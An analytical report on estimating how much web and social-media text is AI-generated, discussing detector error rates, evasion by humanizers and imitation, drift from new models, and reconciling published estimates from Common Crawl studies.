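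With thresholds tuned separately for each type of text, Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI passages in any category before rewriting, Originality.ai at most 5% and GPTZero at most 7%. After rewriting, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages and missed slightly more of the short ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer passages and up to 21% of shorter ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories.

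GPTZero did about as well as Pangram against Epoch AI's imitations but much worse against StealthGPT. The two studies used different models and detector versions, so updates may explain some of the difference. Even so, a detector that does well against one form of evasion may do poorly against another. Neither study tested careful editing by hand.

The tuned thresholds also make the detectors look better than they would in a web survey. Jabarian and Imas tuned them on the same passages they used for the test. With a single threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the unaltered passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with at most about 4% in any category after tuning. Researchers who sample the web can't tune a threshold for each kind of page because they have no labels.

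On passages under 50 words, which are closer in length to social media posts, Pangram still separated human from AI text well, though it missed some kinds of AI news snippets more often. Its false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, which would be a serious problem on a platform where language models wrote few of the posts.

Jabarian and Imas expect detectors, language models and humanizers to keep changing in response to each other, and they recommend regular public audits. Their test used models from 2025. Epoch AI's test is more recent, but Pangram Labs has since released version 4 of its detector and AI companies have released stronger models, so current miss rates could be higher or lower than those measured.

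### Whether detection must eventually fail

Some researchers argue that better language models will make detection impossible. Yang and Menczer summarise the debate as it stood in 2023. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that no detector can work from the text alone if a model's output is indistinguishable from human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that detection remains possible as long as the two differ at all, but requires more text as the difference shrinks.

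The first argument follows from a limit on what any detector can do. The total variation distance between human and AI text is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so

sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

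If the total variation distance between AI and human text is 0.1, a detector that flags 30% of AI texts must also flag at least 20% of human ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by the difference between these two rates, so it also fails as the distance approaches zero.

The reply relies on longer samples. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 55% of AI sentences, independently in each sentence. A detector flags a text if more than 52.5% of its sentences have the feature.

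| Sentences in the text | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 100 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 1,000 | 94% | 5% | 89 points |

If the model improves until the feature appears in 52.5% of its sentences, the detector needs about four times as much text for the same accuracy, because the required length is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the human and model rates. Real detectors combine many features, so they need far less text than this one. But sentences by the same author resemble each other, so extra length helps less than the calculation implies, and a typical web page or tweet has a fixed length.

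Researchers who want only the overall share of AI text can pool sentences from many pages, as the word-frequency methods do. However, errors in the human reference then matter more as models improve. In the example, a one-point error in the human figure would make a collection with no AI text appear 20% AI-generated, or 40% with the improved model.

Epoch AI's results suggest that plainly prompted text was still far from this limit in mid-2026, since two of the detectors caught at least 99% of it without wrongly flagging anyone. A model can become much more capable and still have a recognisable style. Instructions to imitate someone reduce the difference between its writing and a human's, and of these tests, the scientific imitations come closest to the situation that Sadasivan and colleagues describe.

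### Who has a reason to evade

A bot operator whose accounts are detected can lose all of them at once. According to Meta's *Security* page, the company removes each hostile network as a whole. Operators therefore have a reason to make their accounts look human and unlike each other.

Removals change the bot population even if no operator adapts. Suppose a platform starts with 1,000 simple bots and 1,000 sophisticated ones, and removes 60% of the simple bots and 4% of the sophisticated ones. That leaves 400 simple bots and 960 sophisticated ones, which raises the sophisticated share from 50% to 71%. A detector tested on the original mix would miss a larger share of the remaining bots than it missed in the test.

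No central operator deletes AI pages from the web the way social platforms delete bot accounts. Most publishers lose nothing when a detector flags a page, and the page stays online for the next Common Crawl snapshot, so easily detected pages can accumulate.

Some writers have something to lose if their use of AI is detected. A student may fail a course, and an author may have a story or paper rejected. Spam site operators may worry that search engines will rank their sites lower, and propagandists who pose as local journalists need readers to believe them. These groups produce only part of all AI text, and much of what students write never appears on a public web page.

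People can also evade detectors without meaning to. A blogger might give a model five old posts and ask for a new one in the same style to keep the blog consistent. This is the same request as in Epoch AI's test, so a detector would be just as likely to miss the result.

### How much evasion would bias a web-wide share

Suppose 25% of web pages contain AI text. A detector flags 1% of human pages and catches 90% of ordinary AI pages, but only 10% of AI pages whose publishers are evading it. A researcher who does not know about the evasion corrects the flagged share as if the detector caught 90% of all AI pages.

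| Share of AI pages that evade | Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.3% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 22.3% | 23.9% |
| 10% | 21.3% | 22.8% |
| 30% | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 13.8% |

The estimate falls by slightly less than the evading share, so if 10% of AI pages evade detection, it is about 9% too low. A few evaders would change the estimate only slightly, but the error could still exceed the stated uncertainty. Visokay and colleagues report an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which extends about 3% of the estimate in each direction. If the detectors missed evading pages as often as in this example, and the model did not allow for it, evasion by 3% or 4% of publishers would be enough to produce an error that large.

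Evasion in the published tests was usually less effective than this. If a fifth of AI pages were imitations, and the detector missed 10% of those but caught all other AI pages, a true share of 25% would be measured as 24.5%. If a fifth had instead gone through a humanizer that hid half of them, the measured share would be 22.5%. Nobody knows what fraction of AI pages are imitations or have gone through a humanizer, so the fifth is illustrative.

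For bots, the same calculation can give a much larger error. A researcher who measured BotOrNot's sensitivity on the Amazon advertisers would assume that it catches 95% of bots. If the platform's bots were all like the candidate's retweeters, it would catch only 21%. If false positives are ignored, a true bot share of 10% would then be measured as about 2%.

A web-wide estimate can also be nearly right while the estimate for one kind of writing is badly wrong. If evaders produce 2% of all AI pages but half of those on sites posing as newspapers, missing their pages would barely lower the measured share for the whole web, but could reduce the measured share for those sites to little more than half of the true figure. Evasion may also become more common, and the measured share could then level off while the true share kept rising.

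## Telling a rising share from a changing detector

A detector may flag more pages this year than last because more pages contain AI text, or because its error rates have changed. Statisticians call a change in error rates drift, and it can happen even when nobody is trying to evade the detector.

### One flagged share, three unknowns

Each date gives researchers one flagged share, but that share depends on three unknowns: the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages at first and 15% two years later. If its sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate 2% on both dates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a prevalence of (10 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 10% at first and (15 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 17% later. Other combinations would produce the same rise in flags:

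| What changed | Later sensitivity | Later false-positive rate | Later prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prevalence | 80% | 2% | 17% |
| Only the false-positive rate | 80% | 7.6% | 10% |
| Prevalence and sensitivity | 60% | 2% | 22% |

A larger sample would not help to choose between them, because it would only measure the 15% more precisely, and the predicted share is exactly 15% in every row. Better detection of AI pages cannot explain the rise by itself. If the prevalence had stayed at 10% and the detector had begun to catch every AI page, it would have flagged only about 12% of pages.

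To tell a rising share from a changing detector, researchers have to measure the detector's error rates again on each date or assume how they change. The control period provides false-positive rates only up to the end of 2021.

### How far the web estimate depends on an assumption

Visokay and colleagues assumed that each detector's error rates stayed constant throughout the control period, could shift once when it ended, and then stayed at the new level. Their model treats large shifts as unlikely, especially in sensitivity. They also fitted 16 variants of the model and ran a smaller pilot:

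| Assumption about the years after 2021 | Estimated share in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Error rates shift once (15 versions, including the main one) | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| Error rates do not change | 27.7% |
| Prevalence does not change within any kind of page | 5.2% |
| Specificity wanders from one snapshot to the next (pilot) | 9% to 22% |

The data are strong evidence against two of these assumptions. The model fits much worse if the error rates are held constant, and worse still if prevalence is held constant. It could reproduce the rise in flags without any growth in AI text only if Open Pangram was more likely to flag a human-written English page than an AI-written one.

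In the pilot, a model that let specificity move a little in either direction between snapshots fitted about as well as one with a single shift. It treated the late rise in Open Pangram's flags as false positives, and its estimate of prevalence fell towards the end of the series. The final estimate depended on how large a change in specificity the team allowed at each step. Letting specificity change less often did not solve the problem.

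The example with 10% and 15% shows why the data cannot distinguish between the two assumptions. If both dates come after the single shift, the detector has the same error rates on both, so only a rise in prevalence can explain the extra five points. That rise must be at least five points, because each extra point of AI text adds at most one point to the flagged share. If the false-positive rate can instead change between the dates, it could be 2% on the first and 7.6% on the second, which reproduces both flagged shares with no change in prevalence. Nobody knows which of the flagged pages are human-written, so no observation contradicts either account. The control pages cannot help, since they all predate the disputed period.

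Visokay and colleagues therefore describe their final level as conditional on a single change in specificity. Their narrow 95% interval depends on the same assumption. Their finding that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since, also depends on it in part. A single shift in early 2022 cannot produce an acceleration three years later, so under their model, the acceleration comes from AI text. If false positives became more common in 2025, some of the acceleration is spurious. A steady fall in sensitivity would instead hide some of the growth and make the estimate lower than the true share.

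### New models

Developers release new language models every few months, and some write quite differently from their predecessors, so assuming a single shift is a convenient simplification. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how this affects detectors. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. They trained detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier models, set the thresholds to flag 1% of human abstracts, and tested them on rewrites by that company's next model.

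For 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with more than 99% for the previous Meta model. Sensitivity fell suddenly rather than gradually, and the two drops came where the vocabulary had changed most. Detectors trained on any of the three newest OpenAI models also failed on older text, catching at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. This matters for web snapshots, which contain pages from 2023 alongside pages from last month.

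Commercial detectors can also miss much of the text from some models. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites but 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that Pangram flagged only 34% of abstracts by GPT-5.4 after that model's release in March 2026, and did much better after an update in May. In Pangram's own test at the time, the detector had caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. The two results may differ because of the prompts or the length of the texts. Rewritten abstracts are probably harder to detect than most web pages.

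A model's release date is a poor predictor of how well a detector will catch its text. Across the 23 models, Pangram's miss rate was not significantly related to release date. In tests for *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on newer models, probably because its training data covered them better than the small, older ones.

New models can distort a measured trend in either direction. Suppose that 25% of pages contain AI text and a detector catches 90% of it. Ignoring false positives, it flags 22.5% of pages. A new model then starts producing one fifth of the AI text, and the detector catches only 20% of that model's output. Overall sensitivity drops to 76% and the flagged share to 19%, although 25% of pages still contain AI text. When the developer updates the detector, the flagged share rises again.

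### Changes in pages and in human writing

A detector's false-positive rate can change without any new model. Open Pangram has a higher rate on long pages, and pages in Common Crawl have become longer. The change in length has probably had little effect on the overall rate. If we apply Open Pangram's control-period rates for short, medium and long English pages to the mix of lengths in 2019 and in 2026, the overall rate rises only from about 4.4% to 4.5%.

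Page templates could matter more, because they seem to trigger many of Open Pangram's false positives. If a website builder that hosts 2% of all pages introduced a template that always triggered the detector, the false-positive rate would rise by almost two percentage points within months. Visokay and colleagues use separate false-positive rates for different kinds of page, which accounts for a change in the mix of pages but not for a new template within one kind.

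Human writing changes too, but researchers can hardly measure the effect of this after 2022 because they can no longer be sure which texts are human. Ren and colleagues therefore pretended that language models had arrived in 2010. They trained a detector on abstracts from that year and tested it on later human abstracts from arXiv. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. The mixture estimator, which infers an AI share from word frequencies, attributed 2.3% of the 2010 sentences and 15.1% of the 2020 sentences to AI, although almost none of them could have been AI-generated. New research topics may explain part of this drift, so drift on the web could be smaller.

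The team also built a detector that adapts to each year by training on AI rewrites of that year's abstracts and an unlabelled mixture of that year's human and AI text. Its false-positive rate stayed at about 10% from 2010 to 2020. Detectors trained only on 2020 text estimated a rise in AI use since 2020 that was more than three times as large as the adaptive detector's estimate. The smaller rise is probably closer to the truth, and Pangram 3.3.2 gave a similar figure. But the adaptive detector is weaker at detecting AI text, and nobody knows the true share for 2025.

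Some of the change in human writing may come from AI itself. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched unscripted podcasts, where speakers cannot paste in ChatGPT's output, for words that ChatGPT favours. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than expected from the trends of comparable words. The rise was weaker in a sample covering all topics, and "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

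An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that speakers pick up words from chatbots. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

This imitation can explain only a small part of the rise in written "delve". According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), the word appeared in 0.46% of publications in 2022 and 4.3% in 2024. If authors had increased their use of it by 44%, as podcasters did, the share would have reached only about 0.7%. Imitation could still grow as people read more AI text.

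*Style as a Confound* (2026) provides some direct evidence of rising false positives. It reports that several detectors gave higher AI scores to human academic texts collected after ChatGPT's release than to earlier ones. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 92.7% to 96.4%, but that detector was already useless at the lower rate. It is also hard to be certain that nobody used AI for the later texts.

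### Words that writers and models drop

Some signs of AI text fade once people know about them. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in arXiv abstracts month by month. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common from April 2024, just after researchers publicised them as typical of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracts less suspicion, kept rising.

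Either writers or newer models could have caused the fall. Geng and Trotta think writers are the likelier cause, because the fall began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The podcast data supports their view, since "delve" ended up 35% less common than expected in the sample covering all topics. If speakers had merely stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have returned to normal rather than dropping below it. But newer models also contribute, since Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for the word. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) finds that many more style words rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier three-year window since 2014, but cannot separate the two causes.

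Most marker words have lasted longer than "delve". *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words in 2.5 million full papers up to 2025. It found that 796 words surged after 2022, while only 71 rose and then dropped.

Word-frequency estimates come out too low when newer models use the marker words less often. In the earlier example, "crucial" appeared in 10% of human sentences and 40% of AI ones, so a frequency of 16% implied an AI share of 20%. Suppose the true share rises to 30%, but newer models use the word in only 25% of their sentences. "Crucial" then appears in 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 14.5% of all sentences. An estimate that still assumes the old 40% rate gives an AI share of (14.5 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 15%, down from 20%, even though the true share has risen.

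*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reduces this problem by using only marker words whose frequency trend did not change after March 2024, such as "crucial" and "potential". Authors who delete "delve" may not think to delete "potential". Future models might still use the marker words less, so researchers would have to keep checking the list.

### Bots had no clean starting point

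Bot researchers faced the same three unknowns, but they had no bot-free period in which to measure a false-positive rate. They therefore knew the error rates no better at the start of a series than at the end.

Small changes in a detector's error rate can distort trends in the measured share of bots. An increase of about three points in Botometer's false-positive rate would alone produce the whole rise that Keller and Klinger reported among followers of German parties. Changes of this size were quite possible, since the share of US Congress members that Botometer flagged as bots fell by more than 46 points in 13 months.

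Bot researchers also could not rescore accounts in their earlier state, because profiles change and suspended accounts disappear. Common Crawl keeps old versions of web pages, so researchers can rescore those. But the control period becomes less useful each year as its human writing becomes more dated.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers could measure both error rates again on each date. The AI-generated half of the sample is fairly easy to collect, because they can generate text with each new model. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing a new model's vocabulary with earlier models' vocabulary, which would show when a detector most needs retesting.

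Recent human text is harder to get. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write and making sure they don't use AI, and paid writing may differ from what people publish unprompted. Such samples also tend to be small. The AITDNA collection, for example, contains 95 texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, so the sample is too small for tracking small changes.

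Using another detector's output as labels is easier but gives weaker evidence of accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) includes a test on 1,000 news articles and op-eds published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every detector in the test. Pangram 4.1 had labelled 188 of them AI and 812 human. The test therefore measures agreement with Pangram and would not reveal mistakes that a tested detector shares with Pangram.

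Authors could also say how they wrote their texts. This would provide labels for real, recent pages, including mixed ones, but few authors volunteer the information, as the two disclosures in 200 computer science papers showed. Uneven disclosure matters less for measuring a detector's error rates than for estimating AI use. Suppose 25% of authors used AI, and 30% of them answer a questionnaire, compared with 60% of the others. Only 14% of the answers would come from AI users, so the survey would greatly underestimate AI use. The detector's error rates measured on the respondents' texts would still be right, provided respondents answered truthfully and both the AI users and the non-users among them wrote like those who didn't answer. People who hide their AI use may also edit the generated text more carefully, in which case the measured sensitivity would be too high.

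Using different kinds of detectors gives researchers more measurements for each date. With two detectors, they can measure the share of pages that both flag, that only the first flags and that only the second flags. Those three measurements are too few to solve for five unknowns, which are the prevalence and two error rates per detector. Three detectors give seven measurements for seven unknowns, which is in principle enough to solve for all of them without labels. But this works only if the detectors' errors are independent. Open Pangram and Binoculars already miss some of the same pages, and the misses of a third detector from Pangram Labs would overlap more.

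A second detector may still help. Visokay and colleagues scored English pages with both detectors but other pages only with Open Pangram. When they varied how far sensitivity could shift after the control period, the estimate stayed at about 33% for English-only pages but ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% for pages with no English. Better test data for English probably also contributed to the difference.

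Adding detectors one by one can make the measured share of AI-generated text rise even if the real share doesn't. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated an institution that trains a new detector for each model and flags an abstract if any of its detectors does. The institution wrongly flagged 1.4% of human abstracts with one detector and 11.9% with all 23. A single detector trained on all the models wrongly flagged 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

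When researchers switch to a new version of a detector, they should rescore the old samples with it. Otherwise, an improvement in the detector can look like a rise in AI text. Bestvater and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed model for all 49 snapshots. In their comparison with Pangram 3.3, both detectors showed AI text increasing. Some of the largest differences between the two were in snapshots from before ChatGPT, where Pangram 3.3 flagged very few pages. Even a fixed model's error rates can change as the web changes.

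Rescoring also costs money and depends on access. Pangram charges by the word for version 4, so Visokay and colleagues ran it on only a small part of their sample of 5.1 million pages. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished using it, so nobody can now extend their results with the same version. Researchers can keep a downloadable detector, though it may miss more text by newer models. Before a version is retired, researchers could run it and its replacement on the same pages to measure how much of a jump came from the update, but this would not show how often either version flags text that people write today.

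## Comparing published estimates for the web

Published estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated range from 10% to 50%, mainly because researchers counted different things. The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which replaced the firm's earlier study in May 2026 and covers only new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) counts whole websites, and only those whose prose is mostly AI-generated.

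| Study | What it counts | Date | Detector | Correction for errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram | None | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | None | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page each | First half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | None | About 35% |
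| Graphite | New English articles | First quarter of 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | None described | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | False positives and misses | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | False positives and misses | 32.8% |
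| He and colleagues | New English websites with mostly AI-generated prose | January to July 2026 | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | None | At least 20.9% |

### New articles and new websites

Graphite randomly sampled pages from Common Crawl and kept those in English that had at least 100 words, a publication date and the hidden tag that marks a page as an article for search engines. The final sample had 55,400 articles published from January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite used three commercial detectors to classify each article as mainly AI-generated or not, then averaged the three AI-generated shares for each quarter. The average reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and it has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

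Detector errors are unlikely to explain why this figure is so high. In Graphite's tests, the three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles published before ChatGPT. On average, each missed no more than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Visokay and colleagues list Graphite's study as one that corrects for false positives, but Graphite describes only the averaging. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the average error rates would lower the estimate only slightly, to (49.9 − 1.7) / (98.9 − 1.7) = 49.6%.

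The choice of pages is a more likely explanation. Publishers add article tags largely to rank higher in search results, so the sample probably over-represents sites that compete for search traffic. It also leaves out product pages, forums, home pages and any article without a date.

Graphite's earlier study reported that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. It used only Surfer's detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT. In the new series, the AI share first passed half in the last quarter of 2025, at 50.9%, and then fell. If the articles published since ChatGPT are spread evenly over time, each quarter has about 3,000 of them and a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. The data therefore cannot show whether AI or human articles are more common.

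Dolezal and colleagues sampled new websites instead, aiming for 10,000 a month from August 2022 to May 2025. The share that was AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT to about 35%. The near-zero starting share suggests the detector made few false positives on these pages. Dolezal and colleagues also plot fully AI-generated sites as a separate, lower curve, but they give a number only for the combined share.

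In early 2025, one study put the AI share of new material at 35% and the other at nearly 50%. Counting one page per site probably explains part of the difference. A study by He and colleagues found 18 sites that paid their advertising income into one account and had together published more than 290,000 posts. A sample with one page per site could include at most 18 of those posts, while a random sample of articles would include them in proportion to their number.

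### Two figures of 35%

Bestvater and colleagues also report 35%, for pages in the July 2026 snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. They describe this as broadly in line with the result from Dolezal and colleagues. But the two figures are for different populations, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The figure from Dolezal and colleagues covers websites that were new in the first half of 2025. Bestvater and colleagues combined pages from more than three and a half years, including 2023, when AI text was much rarer. They also counted pages rather than sites, and included only pages whose code contains a date.

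Suppose a snapshot has 100 dated pages from each year from 2023 to 2026, and 15%, 30%, 45% and 50% of them, respectively, contain AI text. The combined share is 140 out of 400, or 35%, but the share for 2025 alone is 45%. If both published figures were exactly right for their own populations, dated pages and new websites would probably have different AI shares among pages new in mid-2025.

The dated pages may also be unusual. If 35% of all pages newer than ChatGPT contained AI text, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of older pages, about 26% of the snapshot would have to be newer than ChatGPT to produce the overall rate of 10%. If half of the snapshot is that new, the detector can have flagged only about 19% of the new pages, so it would have flagged undated new pages far less often than dated ones.

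### How Visokay and colleagues reached 24%

Visokay and colleagues set out to estimate the AI-generated share of all pages that Common Crawl had captured, old and new. They used 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. For each snapshot, they ranked domains by PageRank, a measure of how central a site is in the web's network of links, and divided them into six tiers. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, so they included the whole tier. They drew domains at random from the other tiers to bring the total to 20,000, then drew pages at random within each domain. This produced 5.1 million pages with enough text to score.

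Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored the pages that contained English. The team then sorted the pages into 394 groups by language category, length category, type of domain and tier.

For each group in each snapshot, a statistical model estimates the prevalence, *p*. Nobody observes whether a given page contains AI text, so the model adds together the two ways in which each detector result could have come about. For a page that both detectors flag, the probability is

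*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *FPR*₁ × *FPR*₂

The first term covers pages with AI text that both detectors catch, and the second covers human pages that both flag by mistake. For a detector that does not flag the page, 1 − *Se* and 1 − *FPR* take the place of *Se* and *FPR*. In an invented group where 25% of pages contain AI text, both detectors catch 70% of those pages, and their false-positive rates are 5% and 3%:

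| Result | Pages with AI text | Human pages | All pages | Chance that such a page contains AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 49% | 0.15% | 12.4% | 99% |
| Only the first flags it | 21% | 4.85% | 8.9% | 59% |
| Only the second flags it | 21% | 2.85% | 7.4% | 71% |
| Neither flags it | 9% | 92.15% | 71.4% | 3% |

The researchers observe only the shares in the "all pages" column. They use a computer to find the prevalences and error rates that best fit those shares across every group and snapshot. Pages from before 2022 and the labelled test collections limit which error rates are plausible.

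The last step, poststratification, weights each group by its number of pages in the full snapshot. The team deliberately oversampled central sites, where AI text is rarer, so an unweighted average would be too low. The top tier supplied 19% of the English-only pages sampled from before 2022 but holds about 4% of all eligible pages. The weighted estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

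### How far the model depends on one detector

Multiplying the two sensitivities, as the formula does, assumes that the detectors miss AI pages independently, but their misses are correlated. Visokay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, their main English test collection, and 0.48 on another set of English texts.

If the misses in the example had a correlation of 0.27, a researcher who knew the correct error rates but assumed independence would estimate a prevalence of 24.4% instead of 25%. Visokay and colleagues also expect the effect on their estimate to be small, though they have not measured it.

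A bigger problem is that the detectors rarely agree on real pages. In the latest snapshots, Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flags, although it caught between 34% and 73% of the AI texts in the test collections. The fitted model accounts for this with very different sensitivities. Its published parameters imply that Binoculars catches about 18% of recent English pages with AI text, and Open Pangram at least 93%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

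That 93% is much higher than the 72.5% Open Pangram achieved on fully AI-generated English text in the test collections. If 72.5% were right for the web, the same flags would imply that more than 40% of English-only pages contain AI text, instead of 33%. If many of the pages that only Open Pangram flags are human-written, the true share is lower than 33%. The published interval of 1.5 points is too narrow to cover both possibilities.

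### Where the AI text is

Comparisons between kinds of page are more reliable than estimates of the overall level of AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. When the team gave every type of domain the same mix of page language, length and centrality, the figures were 26.4%, 7.0% and 7.5%, so most of the gap remained.

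The two least central tiers, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, hold 70.5% of pages and account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021. Nearly all of their contribution comes from a rising AI share within the tiers, not from growth in the tiers.

The estimate is 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for pages that combine English with another language, and 17.0% for pages with no English. English-only pages have a higher estimate than pages with no English in every version of the model, by 5 to 20 points. The range is 11 to 20 points without the version that has no growth in AI text over time, which fits the data very badly.

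The model attributes about 1.9% of pages to AI in December 2021, when the true share must have been close to zero. For .gov pages, the 2021 figure is 1.8%, nearly a third of the 2026 estimate. For sites with low estimates, the increase since 2021 is therefore a better guide to AI use than the 2026 level.

### The same archive and detector, 10% and 33%

Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for English-only pages a month later. Both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. The extra month explains less than one point of the gap, since the estimated share was rising by 10.8 points a year. Sampling error also explains little, because a random sample of 10,000 pages has a margin of error of about 0.6 points for a share of 10%.

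The largest difference is probably in which pages were counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Bestvater and colleagues describe no minimum length. About 42% of Common Crawl's captures fall below that 500-character minimum. If the same proportion of English pages did, and the detector flagged none of them, then flagging 33% of eligible pages would mean flagging 19% of all pages.

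The studies also ran the detector on different text. Visokay and colleagues used a program that isolates a page's main text. Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's own plain-text files, which remove the code but can keep menus, cookie notices and footers. On a page with one AI-written paragraph, that extra text could lower the score to below the threshold.

The thresholds also differed, and Visokay and colleagues' procedure flagged pages more readily. On pages from before ChatGPT, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages, while Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1% of English-language pages. Differences in the text could also have contributed to this gap.

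Correcting for errors probably matters less here, because at the high sensitivity the fitted model implies, false positives and misses on English-only pages nearly cancel out. Which pages count as English may matter more. If Bestvater and colleagues' sample included pages that mix English with another language, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues would be about 28%, not 33%.

Visokay and colleagues try to reconcile the two results. They calculate that Open Pangram would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of all English-language pages if they had not extracted the main text or excluded short pages. They write that this range "brackets" the 10%, but 10% is three points below its lower end. They do not show how they calculated the range. Running both procedures on the same few thousand pages would show which step accounts for the remaining gap.

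The studies agree better on where AI text is common:

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026, flagged | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Visokay and colleagues' figures are about three times as high as the other study's for both .com and .org, even though they include pages in other languages. The two procedures therefore seem to differ by a fairly constant factor where AI text is common. The ratio is larger on .edu and .gov sites, but both studies' figures there are close to their error rates.

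The 33% figure is more relevant to how much of the web's English prose involves AI, because pages with hardly any text provide little evidence about prose. The share of all English pages, including very short ones, is lower, somewhere between 10% and 19%.

### A level share of new articles and a faster rise overall

Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has barely changed since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues estimate that over the same period the AI share of all English-only pages rose by 10.8 percentage points a year, up from 6.7 in the two years to January 2025.

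The overall share of AI text can keep rising after its share of new articles levels off, but this does not easily explain why the rise would speed up. If AI text makes up half of new pages, each new batch raises the overall share by less as that share approaches half.

AI text may have kept spreading on pages that Graphite excluded, such as descriptions of services. Site owners may also have used language models to rewrite old pages, or new pages may have started to appear faster. Among sites in Bing's search results, He and colleagues found some evidence of faster publishing. After ChatGPT's release, the typical site with mostly AI text had 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses as before, while the typical other site had 0.7 times as many. Finally, Open Pangram's false positives may have become more common, which Visokay and colleagues' data cannot rule out.

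Bestvater and colleagues found evidence of a rise in AI text without using a detector. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, they counted features that language models overuse. Em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026, with almost all of the increase after mid-2024. The use of words on a list that includes "tapestry" and "pivotal" doubled by early 2024 and has changed little since. The different timing suggests that these counts reflect the habits of particular models as well as the amount of AI text, so they cannot show whether growth in AI text sped up.

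### Websites that are mostly AI-generated

He et al. wanted to identify sites where nearly all the prose is AI-generated, not sites where someone has used a model to polish a few pages. They took 15 pages from each site, removed text that appeared on several pages, and scored each page with Binoculars. A simple classifier then labeled each site based on the spread of its 15 scores.

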